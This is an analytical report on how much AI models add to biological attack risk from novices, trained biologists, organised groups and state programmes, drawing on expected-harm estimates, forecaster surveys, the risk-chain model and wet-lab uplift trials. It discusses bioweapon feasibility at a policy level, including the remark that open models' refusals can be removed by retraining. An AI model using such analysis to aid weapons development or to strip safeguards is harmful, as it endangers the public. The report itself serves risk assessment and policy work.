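Nearly half of the rise depends on the guess that novices become twice as willing to try. If their intent stayed the same, the annual chance would rise to 0.68% instead of 1.13%, and the PhDs' share of the rise would be 22%. The guess is reasonable, since people are more likely to attempt something they expect to work. But Righetti does not apply it to PhDs, whose chance of success also doubles in his scenario.

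Ability and intent also multiply each other's effects. Righetti finds that median deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only graduates' laboratory success rises, to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their intent rises, to one per million. If both rise, median deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

Even if a model enabled all the PhDs to make the virus, instead of 40%, they would account for only about 35% of the rise, because there are so few of them and a fifth can already do it.

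A larger gap in intent between the classes could reverse the ranking, though. If novices were about seven times less likely to try than Righetti assumes, PhDs would account for as much of the rise as all novices together. His interval for graduates' intent runs from 0.003 to 0.3 per million, so a sevenfold error is well within it. In the larger survey, the median answers implied that experts were a hundred times as likely to try as non-experts, not ten times. With a hundredfold gap between PhDs and graduates, PhDs would account for about 58% of the rise. Righetti gives these answers little weight because some were absurdly high, such as one person in a thousand. He is probably right to doubt the absolute numbers, which would imply more than one serious attempt a year by PhDs alone. But forecasters can overestimate intent in both classes and still be right about the ratio between them.

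A sevenfold difference in deaths per attempt would have the same effect as a sevenfold difference in intent. Righetti assumes that deaths per attempt don't differ, but both groups of reviewers thought that an attack's chance of becoming an epidemic depends on the attacker's training. Smaller differences in intent and deaths per attempt can also combine. If novices were a third as likely to try as he assumes, and PhDs' attacks were three times as deadly, PhDs would account for slightly more expected harm than novices.

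The choice between known and novel agents could matter even more. In a second scenario, an AI model or another tool also helps to find a more dangerous virus. Righetti raises the average death toll of an epidemic from 2.5 million to 10 million and the chance of one from 20% to 30%. The number of capable people stays at 981,000, but annual deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000. He applies these increases to every class, although many of the experts he interviewed doubted that an individual, especially a non-expert, could discover such a virus. If only PhDs could use the help, they would account for about 60% of the added deaths. Righetti's estimates therefore support a novice criterion for known agents but are inconclusive for novel ones.

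### The 2001 anthrax letters

Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the anthrax letters, was an anthrax researcher. The letters killed five people. According to Righetti, they were the deadliest biological terrorist attack between 1970 and 2019, and all such attacks in that period killed nine people in total.

The 2001 anthrax letters give a rough check on the estimate for PhDs' intent. If 150,000 trained biologists had the means throughout the 25 years since then, one attack amounts to about 0.27 attempts per million such people a year. This is close to Righetti's 0.3, but the match is partly luck. Starting the count in the year of the attack makes attacks look more frequent, and with a single event the true rate could easily be several times higher or many times lower. The letters were also not an attempt to start an epidemic, since anthrax does not spread from person to person as influenza does,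 so the rate of attempts at an epidemic could be much lower.

*How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet attacks remain extremely rare. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that having the skills doesn't necessarily make someone want to use a biological weapon. The rarity of attacks is good evidence that few trained people have a motive, but it doesn't show that motive is any more common among untrained people, whose failed or abandoned attempts may never become public.

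The case is a strong argument for vetting people who work with dangerous pathogens, but a weaker one for a compute ceiling. An anthrax specialist already knows most of what he could learn about anthrax from a model, so using one would probably raise his chance of success only slightly. A ceiling would do more to reduce the risk from a biologist in another field who lacks one or two of the necessary skills.

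### What forecasters expect

Forecasters have also estimated how the risk would change with AI capabilities. The larger survey that Righetti drew on was the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

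The institute later surveyed 77 people about a wet-lab trial in which AI models gave novices no significant advantage. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the respondents' forecasts from before and after they learned the result. The event they forecast was similar to the earlier one, except that $1 trillion in damage also counted.

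| Survey | Assumption | Median annual risk |
|---|---|---|
| First, experts only | None | 0.3% |
| First, experts only | AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| First, experts only | AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% |
| First, experts only | The same, with strong safeguards | 0.4% |
| Second, before the result | None | 0.3% |
| Second, after the result | None | 0.2% |
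| Second, after the result | In a future trial, 25% of novices succeed with AI and 5% without | 0.7% |
| Second, after the result | In a future trial, half of novices succeed with AI | 1.3% |

These percentages aren't directly comparable with Righetti's, because the forecasters considered every kind of attacker, and Parry and colleagues also count accidental releases as human-caused. The surveys don't divide the risk between novices and experts either, but they give some idea of how much forecasters think it depends on novices' abilities. In the second survey, a fivefold advantage for novices roughly doubled the median forecast. If novices were the main source of the risk, one would expect a larger increase, unless the forecasters thought other obstacles would stop most of them. Accidents and better-trained attackers probably account for much of the rest of the risk.

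The conditional forecasts are not entirely consistent. The median expert gave a higher risk if AI did well on a troubleshooting test than if half of all non-experts could make influenza, even though a model that gave non-experts this ability would almost certainly do well on the test too. The experts may have taken a good test result as a sign that AI would help trained people, but the difference is small and could be noise.

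The forecasters' record is also mixed, because they underestimated how well models would do on a test and overestimated how much models would help beginners in a laboratory. Most participants in the first survey did not expect AI to match the top virologists on the test until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute found that an OpenAI model had done so by April 2025. In the second survey, the median respondent expected 27% of novices with AI to complete the trial's core tasks, but only about 5% did. These errors are a reason to prefer trials with people over test scores when setting a ceiling.

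The forecast with safeguards assumes that developers keep their models closed and resistant to tricks that get around their refusals, and that the law requires suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Under those conditions, the median expert put the risk at 0.4%, just above the starting point of 0.3%. If that is right, a ceiling would prevent an increase of only about 0.1 percentage points where the safeguards work, compared with nearly a full point where there are none. Righetti's estimates leave out safeguards, and he recommends targeted measures, which he likens to requiring seatbelts instead of banning cars. The case for a ceiling is therefore strongest if governments doubt that they can keep capable models closed.

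### A model that helps only trained people

The model in Righetti's scenario already helps novices a great deal. A less capable model might help PhDs first, since they need help with fewer steps. If it doubled the PhDs' success rate and helped no one else, the annual chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.16% to 0.28% on Righetti's point estimates, adding about 2,900 expected deaths a year.

The less capable model would add 2,900 expected deaths a year, an eighth of the harm that the more capable model would add. But if the less capable model needed less training compute, a government that found 2,900 expected deaths a year unacceptable would have to set its ceiling low enough to stop models from helping PhDs, even though novices account for most of the harm from the more capable model.

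## Adding organised groups and state programmes to the estimate

Righetti's estimates leave out organised groups and state programmes. These are harder to fit into the same formula because there are very few of them and nobody has surveyed how often they would succeed with and without an AI model. The available evidence consists of a theoretical model of how attackers' power trades off against their numbers, a short historical record, and a dispute among security specialists about whether AI changes much for states.

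### The risk chain

In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) ask whether the many attackers with few resources or the few with great resources pose the greater biological risk. They treat an attack as a chain of N steps from intention to event, and an attacker must complete every step.

They make two main assumptions. First, attackers' power follows a power law. Each doubling of power cuts the number of attackers by the same factor, so weak attackers are very common and strong ones very rare. Second, an attacker's chance of passing a step is a sigmoid (S-shaped) function of their power. It is close to zero for the weakest attackers, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off near certainty for the strongest.

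The steps are independent, so an attacker who passes one step with probability s passes all N with probability s^N. If there are n such attackers and each tries once, the expected number of successes is n × s^N. The ratio of strong attackers' successes to weak attackers' successes is then:

(n_strong ÷ n_weak) × (s_strong ÷ s_weak)^N

The first factor is a small fraction that does not depend on N. The second is larger than one and grows exponentially with N. Strong attackers therefore account for most successes if the chain is long enough, however many more weak attackers there are, while weak attackers account for most if it is short.

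For example, suppose the number of attackers with power x is proportional to 1/x², and their chance of passing each step is x² ÷ (1 + x²), so an attacker with a power of 1 has a 50% chance. If an attack has N steps, the most likely perpetrator has a power of √(N − 1). That is the weakest attacker when there is one step, an attacker with a power of 2 when there are five, and one with a power of 3 when there are ten. There are nine times as many attackers at a power of 1 as at a power of 3, but the weaker attacker passes all ten steps about 0.1% of the time and the stronger one about 35%. The most likely perpetrator is still not the most powerful attacker, because once someone passes nearly every step, more power hardly helps, while the number of attackers keeps falling.

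The next table also uses invented numbers as an illustration. In it, 10,000 weak attackers each have a 50% chance of succeeding at each step, and 10 strong attackers each have a 95% chance.

| Steps (N) | Expected successes, weak | Expected successes, strong | Strong attackers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 9.5 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 313 | 7.7 | 2% |
| 10 | 9.8 | 6.0 | 38% |
| 15 | 0.3 | 4.6 | 94% |
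| 20 | 0.01 | 3.6 | 99.7% |

The two classes pose equal risk at just under 11 steps. Shortening the chain from 15 steps to 10 turns the weak attackers from a minor source of risk into the main one, which is why Sandberg and Nelson warn that weaker actors can quickly overtake stronger ones as the chain gets shorter.

### The likely perpetrator and the added harm

The risk chain shows who would probably be responsible if an attack happened. A negotiator also needs to know whose chance of success an AI model would raise, because the most likely attacker can be the one the model helps least.

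In the row with 15 steps, strong attackers account for 94% of successes. If an AI model raises the weak attackers' chance of success at each step from 50% to 70%, and the strong attackers' from 95% to 99%, the weak attackers' expected successes rise from 0.3 to about 47, and the strong attackers' from 4.6 to 8.6. Weak attackers account for about 92% of that increase, although they posed very little of the original risk. In Righetti's figures, too, trained biologists account for most of today's risk but a small part of the increase.

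The example depends heavily on the assumption that the AI model helps with every step. An attacker's chance of completing the chain can't be higher than their chance at its hardest step. Suppose only one in 100,000 weak attackers can complete one of the 15 steps, and the AI model doesn't help with that step. Even if the model made success at the other 14 steps certain, the expected number of successes among 10,000 weak attackers would be only 0.1. That would be a 16,000-fold improvement on their previous chances, but still a small risk compared with the strong attackers'. The abstract of *Who Should We Fear More* says that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on what actors can do.

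### Montague's objection

Michael Montague of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security believes that such a step exists. In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (2023), he argues that a biological weapon could cause a global catastrophe only if it spreads by itself and is new to the people defending against it. But a new agent is also new to its maker, who can't calculate how it would spread outside a laboratory. Its spread depends mostly on the surroundings, and the maker would have to measure it through repeated and expensive testing. Montague judges this step to be tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times harder than the ones before it.

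Montague presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, who in his summary found that weak actors, as a class, "represent the bulk of the danger". But the first result in their abstract is that the likely perpetrator is highly powered, and weak actors take over only as the number of steps falls. Montague seems to have taken the second case, in which biotechnology has already removed many of the obstacles, as their overall conclusion. It would be unfair to cite Sandberg and Nelson in favour of either a novice or an expert criterion, because which actors pose the most danger depends on the number of steps and how hard each one is.

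Montague accepts the risk chain but disagrees about one of its inputs. He also argues that AI would not make the testing step much easier, because the attacker lacks data about the outside world, which neither a better understanding of biology nor more computing power can replace. If he is right, an AI model's help with all the other steps would hardly change the risk from lone actors with novel agents.

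Montague's figure of "tens of millions" for the size of the obstacle is a judgement not based on measurements, so it is hard to know how much weight to give it. His argument also covers only novel agents, because someone who uses a known agent does not need to find out whether it spreads. Montague concedes this but replies that a known agent does less damage because defenders already understand it. If smallpox returned, for example, doctors would have vaccines and tests, and officials would know from the first diagnosis that they faced a global emergency. That is a good reason to expect fewer deaths than from an unknown disease, but the number could still be very large. Righetti's average of 2.5 million deaths is for an epidemic of a known virus. Montague's objection therefore weakens the case for worrying about novices with novel agents but leaves the case about known agents largely unchanged.

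He arrives at organised groups by elimination. Individuals can't afford the testing, and he thinks states mostly avoid biological weapons because they have easier ways to make war. That leaves ideologically motivated organisations large enough to pay for a development programme but small enough to escape notice. He names two past examples, Aum Shinrikyo and the Rajneeshee movement.

### What organised groups have managed

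Aum Shinrikyo is the most informative case because it had nearly everything an attacker is thought to need. It had about $60 million, its own facilities, members with postgraduate scientific training, and leaders who wanted mass casualties. Its chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13 people and injured thousands. It also tried several times to use biological agents, apparently without killing anyone.

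Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes, has an explanation for such failures. According to Eukaryote Writes Blog's summary of her book, much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, meaning that people hold it in their heads and pass it on by working together. Programmes do well when their phases are closely integrated and staff exchange ideas. Secrecy prevents this and forces leaders to take their subordinates' results on trust.

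Her explanation could support either side of the argument about AI. If the missing knowledge can be learned only at the bench, a chatbot would not have solved Aum's problem. But if the cult's scientists mainly lacked an experienced colleague to tell them what they were doing wrong, an AI model might have been quite a good substitute, without the risk that a human colleague would go to the police. We can't tell from the historical record which is closer to the truth.

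Other groups have had fewer resources and achieved less. Al-Qaeda in Iraq added chlorine to its bombs, but the former CIA officer who led operations against the group told the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point that the deaths came from the blasts rather than the chlorine. The group's successor, the Islamic State, used crude chlorine devices dozens of times against Iraqi and Kurdish forces.

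Organised groups already use AI, though mostly for purposes other than weapons. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) reports that propaganda is the most common use, that Islamic State operatives have asked AI models about homemade bombs, and that a study of Boko Haram found the Nigerian group using AI to plan attacks and fix weapons. These cases show that such groups will take help where they can get it. They also suggest that the groups want help with weapons they already know to work, which is some evidence against a sudden turn to biological weapons.

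In worldwide data on terrorist attacks from 1968 to 2008, Clauset (2009) found that larger and more experienced organisations attacked more often, but the severity of an attack did not depend on size or experience. In the expected-harm formula, size therefore raised the number of attempts but not the deaths per attack. The finding may not apply to biological weapons, because most of the attacks in the data involved guns and explosives, which a small cell can use about as well as a large organisation. But it is a reason not to multiply the deaths per attack for organised groups just because they have more money.

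For a rough estimate of the risk from organised groups, suppose that one group with Aum's means and motives appears every thirty years, and that an AI model raises its chance of making and releasing a known virus by 50 percentage points. With Righetti's 20% chance of an epidemic and 2.5 million deaths, this adds about 8,000 expected deaths a year. A similar calculation gives about 24,000 for all lone actors, including about 2,900 for trained biologists. Organised groups would therefore add more expected deaths than skilled lone actors but fewer than novices. However, the frequency comes from a single case, and a 50-point rise is generous given that Aum failed despite its trained staff. With a ten-point rise, organised groups would add fewer than 2,000 expected deaths a year.

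Novel agents could change this ranking. With the higher values from Righetti's second scenario (a 30% chance of an epidemic and 10 million deaths), a ten-point rise for one group every thirty years adds 10,000 expected deaths a year, and a 50-point rise adds 50,000. If Montague is right that lone actors cannot develop such agents, only organised groups and states would contribute to this part of the risk. But if the agents are that hard to develop, a 50-point rise is also very unlikely.

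### What state programmes have managed

State programmes vary widely in size. South Africa's and Iraq's had budgets on roughly the same scale as Aum's. The United States ran an offensive biological programme from the Second World War until 1969. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and continued in secret after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons.

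Ouagrham-Gormley counts all four as failures because they produced few military results for what they spent. That verdict fits Iraq and South Africa better than the Soviet Union. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Soviet scientists developed agents with properties not previously seen in nature, including resistance to treatment. The same article finds no evidence that any state tried to build a biological weapon capable of ending humanity. But Germany used biological weapons against animals in the First World War, and Japan used them to cause a plague epidemic in China in the Second.

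A state can also cause deaths without deciding to attack anyone. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, about seven times as many as all biological terrorism killed between 1970 and 2019 by the count Righetti uses. The formula for expected harm misses such accidents because it starts from people who try to attack. For states, it needs an added term equal to the number of programmes times the yearly chance of an escape times the deaths that would follow. Anthrax does not pass easily from person to person, so the Sverdlovsk outbreak ended on its own, but the escape of a contagious agent could kill far more people.

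Erath (2026) writes in *Time To Fund the OPCW* that chemical weapons have killed thousands of people and injured many times more since 1993, when states signed the convention that prohibits them. Governments that have already used a chemical weapon do not need an AI model to explain it. Although their attacks account for a lot of the existing harm, they probably account for very little of the harm that AI would add.

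### Which states are thought to have programmes now

The main public source is the US government's annual report on compliance with arms-control treaties. The State Department (2025) concludes that Russia has "a highly capable state BW program" that can produce and deploy biological agents for a range of military purposes. It traces this capability to knowledge and facilities inherited from the Soviet Union, and reports that renovation of a former Soviet military virology centre at Sergiyev Posad continued in 2024.

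Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025) quotes the same report's description of a "dedicated, national-level offensive" programme in North Korea, with capabilities dating back to at least the 1960s. The report also raises concerns about research in Iran. The Washington Times (2025) reports that China's military continued biological and toxin research with potential military applications in 2024 and was using AI in it.

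These are one government's conclusions about its rivals, and outsiders cannot check the intelligence behind them. The report asserts that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes but only expresses concern about research in China and Iran. The statement about China indicates that a state's military finds AI worth using in this field, but it does not show whether AI has affected the results.

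### The dispute over states and groups

Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson argue in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (February 2026) that AI safety testing fixates on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and leaves threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". Hersman is a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Nelson co-wrote the risk-chain paper.

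Part of Hersman and Nelson's complaint is that making a chemical weapon involves entirely different technical steps from making a virus, so a test of one is a poor guide to the other. They believe chemical attacks and explosives are more probable than an engineered pandemic and could still kill many people. The other part is that AI companies lack the classified intelligence needed to judge what states and groups can do, and governments do not see how suspicious users behave. Hersman and Nelson also worry that AI can help people get around export controls and hide what they are doing, which would be at least as useful to a state under sanctions as to an individual.

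Hersman and Nelson are right that lone actors get most of the attention, as the companies' thresholds and Righetti's choice of scenario both show. But the neglect of states and organised groups isn't evidence that they pose a large risk. Hersman and Nelson don't estimate how much AI would add to the harm from these actors, so their article supports studying them more than it supports basing a ceiling on them.

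In his reply, *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, the defence analyst Al Mauroni points out that states with biological weapons programmes could manage with agents known for decades. He asks why Russia, China, North Korea or Iran would want to use an AI model to develop a new one. An attack that caused mass casualties would leave other evidence of who was responsible, so using a new agent would not conceal the attacker's identity for long. He challenges his opponents to name a terrorist group that has such ambitions today.

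Mauroni is equally sceptical about loners. Following a 2005 study of bioterrorism by Milton Leitenberg, he lists five things an attacker has to do and grants that an AI model without safeguards could help with the middle three. He argues that acquiring the right agent at the start and delivering it at the end would remain big obstacles. On the risk chain, he seems to conclude too much from this, because the chances at each step multiply. Help with three of the five steps could raise the overall chance many times over even if the other two stay as hard as before, though those two would still limit how high it can go.

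His argument about states is stronger, at least for known agents. If a government can already produce a known agent, an AI model can hardly raise its chance of success. Whether to use the agent is a political decision. The government may hold back because it fears retaliation or the spread of a contagious disease to its own population, and an AI model removes neither reason.

Deterrence is less reassuring about the development of new agents. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* warns that mutual deterrence could itself give states a reason to build more dangerous biological weapons, particularly if the treaty banning them broke down. After the COVID-19 pandemic, a Washington think tank set out one scenario in which many countries adopt biological weapons as a deterrent and another in which shared fear brings them closer together, according to *Biosafety and biosecurity challenges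 during the COVID-19 pandemic and beyond*. Recent events make the first scenario seem slightly more likely. Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*, notes that the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons expired in February 2026, and predicts that the agreements on chemical and biological weapons will be the next to disappear unless governments and arms-control specialists change course. If that happens, deterrence would be a plausible answer to Mauroni's question about motive.

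### What acceleration would add for a state

An AI model could speed up a state programme. This would help little with a known agent that the government already has. With a novel agent, the added harm depends on whether and when the programme would have succeeded without the model. If it would have succeeded five years later, the model adds only the risk of use or escape during those five years. If it would never have succeeded, the added risk lasts as long as the weapon exists. Anthropic's older threshold for state programmes treated accelerating existing work and designing new weapons as examples of the same thing, although the second could do far more harm.

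A state is also the attacker most able to finish developing a novel agent. It can pay for the testing that Montague considers the decisive obstacle, and it has the staff to act on a model's suggestions. If AI models contribute to original weapons research, state programmes will probably be the first to turn that contribution into a working weapon.

AI may help a weapons programme more by letting it stay small and secret than by speeding it up. If Ouagrham-Gormley is right that secret programmes suffer because their staff cannot talk to one another, an AI model that can answer questions in every relevant field could give an isolated team some of the expertise it would otherwise have to recruit. The team could then be smaller, which would make it harder for foreign intelligence services to detect. Montague's preferred defence relies on serious programmes being large and visible, so it would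 work less well against such a team.

A state starting its first programme would then probably benefit most. Russia has experienced institutes and decades of accumulated knowledge. A government in the position of Iraq or South Africa in the 1980s, with money and a motive but few specialists, has much more to gain. This also answers part of Mauroni's argument, because the states he lists need AI least. Each new programme would add to the risk of an accident, even if its government never intended to use the weapon.

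### Which class would dominate

The positions in the dispute lead to different answers about added harm.

| Position | Class that would account for most of the added harm |
|---|---|
| Sandberg and Nelson's chain, if AI models ease or remove most steps | Novices, because of their numbers |
| The same chain, if one step stays very hard | Whoever can pass that step, usually organised groups or state programmes |
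| Montague | Organised groups with novel agents, though AI would not remove their main obstacle |
| Hersman and Nelson | Unknown, because nobody has examined groups and states closely enough |
| Mauroni | No class by much; states least of all, because they can already use known agents |

For known agents, the case for basing the ceiling on novices still holds when organised groups and state programmes are added to the estimate. Established state programmes have little to gain from AI, and organised groups with the right motives are too rare to add as much risk as novices unless AI enormously raises their chance of success.

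Even a very small rise in the chance that a state programme's novel agent is used or escapes could add as many expected deaths as lone actors would. On Righetti's point estimates, lone actors with known viruses would add about 24,000 expected deaths a year. A novel agent that killed 10 million people would match this if AI raised its yearly chance of use or escape by 0.24 percentage points. Spread over five programmes, that is about one chance in 2,000 per programme per year. If the agent killed 100 million people, one chance in 20,000 would be enough. No historical record or expert survey can reliably distinguish between one in 2,000 and one in 20,000, so a negotiator can't dismiss state programmes just because there are few of them. But a ceiling based on state programmes would assume that AI models help expert teams with original weapons research, which researchers can at least test.

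## Testing whether a model helps novices

The case for basing a ceiling on novices depends on whether an AI model can substantially raise an untrained person's chance of making a known agent. Researchers test this by giving models exam questions, having novices answer questions or write plans with a model's help, and having novices do harmless laboratory work. Exam questions are quick and cheap but least like what an attacker would have to do. Laboratory trials come closest, and their results so far are much less alarming than the exam scores.

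### What a high test score means

The best-known exam is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting failed experiments. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer earns credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one.

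The baseline is the score of human experts. The experts had not seen the questions before, had 15 to 30 minutes for each, and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the virologists on questions from their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a US non-profit that tests AI models.

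The July 2026 version of the VCT has 279 questions, 172 of which need images. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for the other 107. Experts answered 21.1% of them correctly, and Beam, which Reflection has published openly, answered 52% correctly.

All-or-nothing scoring makes this gap look larger than it is. If every question had seven statements, someone who judged each statement correctly 80% of the time would get about 21% of the questions right, and a model that judged each correctly 91% of the time would get about 52%. The model would still be better, but virologists who scored 21% could still be judging most statements correctly.

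METR notes that AI companies used to rule out danger partly on the grounds that their models scored below experts. Such scores were never conclusive, because a novice can learn a lot from a model that knows less than a virologist. Most leading models now outscore the experts, so the comparison can't rule out danger for them. On a similar test about human pathogens, all 13 open models that Reflection compared scored between 48% and 61%, against an expert reference of 31%. They included OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, one of the two models that MIRI used to mark the frontier of 2025. A novice criterion based on such scores would already prohibit all 13.

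Newer tests are designed to be closer to everyday laboratory work. BioBasicsBench, which OpenAI published on 6 November 2026, gives models microscope images, photographs of bacterial colonies and instrument readings from 100 real tasks, as DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026) reports. It should show whether a model can interpret what a novice sees at the bench, but it doesn't test whether the novice would notice that something is wrong, ask about it and act on the answer.

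### Novices at a desk

Planning trials involve novices but no laboratory work. Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten came from subjects such as English and philosophy and alternated between working with and without AI models. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and most did a single coding task, with or without models. The study used eight sets of biology problems, and participants spent up to 13 hours on the longest.

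Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Expert scores were available for four of the eight sets, and novices with models beat the experts on three of those four.

The figure of 4.16 may be a ratio of odds, which would correspond to a smaller ratio of scores. Zhang and colleagues describe a roughly fourfold rise on the human-pathogen test as their most extreme result, and an average ratio of scores could hardly be that high. The comparison with experts is uneven because the experts had no AI models and worked to a time limit. It shows that a novice with a model can outscore an expert without one on written questions.

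More surprisingly, the models often scored higher on their own than the novices did when using them. Some participants must have rejected good answers or failed to get them. The trial also may not have measured what participants learned, because someone who pasted in a question and copied the answer would show large uplift without learning anything they could use in a laboratory.

Anthropic's planning trial of Claude Opus 4 was harder to pass by copying, because participants had to write a whole plan. They scored roughly 63% with Claude and about 25% with only the internet, a 2.53-fold difference. That is a large improvement, but the trial was so small that chance could have changed the ratio a lot in either direction. The graders could judge only the plans, not whether participants could carry them out.

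Reflection's planning trial, from November 2026, compared Beam with Kimi K3, an open Chinese model. Ten novices used each model, and the mean score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3.

The difference is far larger than the two models' knowledge would suggest. On the text-only part of the VCT, Beam scored 52% and Kimi K3 50.5%, and on the human-pathogen test they scored 61% and 60%. Kimi K3 was about ten points better on two tests of general biology, but that is unlikely to explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that Beam refused to help. Reflection reports that Beam refuses or deflects 88.9% of harmful requests. This is reassuring about people who use Beam as published, but anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it to stop refusing. Anyone setting a ceiling on training compute has to consider what a model could do after such retraining, and on the knowledge tests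 Beam looks about as capable as Kimi K3.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest wet-lab trial, run by Active Site, a US research non-profit. Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

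The researchers blocked the internet group from using AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines. The group's access was fairly close to the 2021 baseline in OpenAI's framework.

The trial ran from June to August 2025. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to complete five tasks. Hong and colleagues call three of these the core tasks because together they resemble the work of making a virus, in this case a harmless one. Participants received goals but no instructions, worked alone and could try each task as often as they liked. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each came from. The success rates below come mostly from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary of the trial.

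| Task | Internet and AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. In the last row, four people succeeded in the AI group and five in the other, so two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order. The ratio between the groups could plausibly be anything from 0.24 to 2.62.

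Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model, an analysis they had not planned before the trial. It gives a ratio of 1.42 for a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and an 85.5% probability that AI models help at all. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked and finished the cell task about six days sooner, which also suggests a modest benefit.

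How conclusive the trial's result looks depends on whether a criterion measures help as a ratio or as a difference. The trial can't exclude a doubling of novices' success rate, but a standard calculation from the published counts gives a 95% interval for the difference of about ten percentage points worse with AI to seven points better. A government that had set its threshold at a ten-point rise could reasonably have concluded that the models of mid-2025 were below it, at least for eight weeks of work on these tasks.

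However, eight weeks may be too short, since the survey answers Righetti used suggest that most graduates who succeed would need far longer. If models mainly help people get past early obstacles and keep going, much of the benefit would appear after the trial ended.

The AI group did better in a smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, but the results are hard to interpret. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, gave ten employees without laboratory experience a three-day task with harmless bacteria. On the first attempt, three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model finished, compared with one of the five with only the internet. After a second attempt, the totals were four with o1 and three without. They were three and two when success required a final chemical analysis to find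 the intended product. Specialists also gave brief guidance to anyone who got stuck, which an isolated attacker would not have.

Romero-Severson and colleagues describe the trial as a pilot and learned more from watching the participants than from counting successes. In preparatory sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice. It repeatedly generated instructions to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. An experienced biologist would have ignored them, but a beginner might spend an hour looking for the button.

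### Why laboratory results fall short of test scores

The red button illustrates one explanation Hong and colleagues give for the gap between tests and laboratory work. Experts write the exam questions, using the right technical terms and including the relevant details. A novice may not know what to ask, which details matter or whether the answer is wrong. A model can therefore have expert knowledge that a novice cannot extract or use.

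Participants' views fit this explanation. Between the second week and the eighth, belief that the models were helping fell in the AI group, while belief that AI would have helped rose in the internet group. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like.

The participants may also have been poor at using AI. They had four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is often the easiest way to ask what has gone wrong. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not clearly more likely to succeed at the cell task. The trial can't show what a highly skilled user would have achieved.

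METR points out that a trial measures a model's ability and its users' ability together. A model can therefore become more useful to novices without more training compute, as people get better at using it. It can also become more useful when it is given new software for planning or for operating other tools, which the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) identifies as a way to raise capability above that of the bare model. A ceiling based on how novices perform today would need some margin for both kinds of improvement.

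### Missing skill or bad advice

The most common explanation for the poor laboratory results is that novices lack tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how that comes with practice. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, argues that AI gives people knowledge but not practical skill. Equipment has quirks, living material spoils, and there are no colleagues to notice mistakes. She adds that if a process has seven steps, each with an even chance of success, fewer than one attempt in a hundred succeeds. She sees the Active Site trial as confirmation, particularly since its virus was simpler than influenza and nobody had to deploy a weapon.

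If a model raised the chance of success at each of three of Olvera's seven steps from 50% to 90%, nearly six times as many attempts would succeed. Low overall odds therefore don't show that AI adds little risk, and the same is true of Mauroni's five steps.

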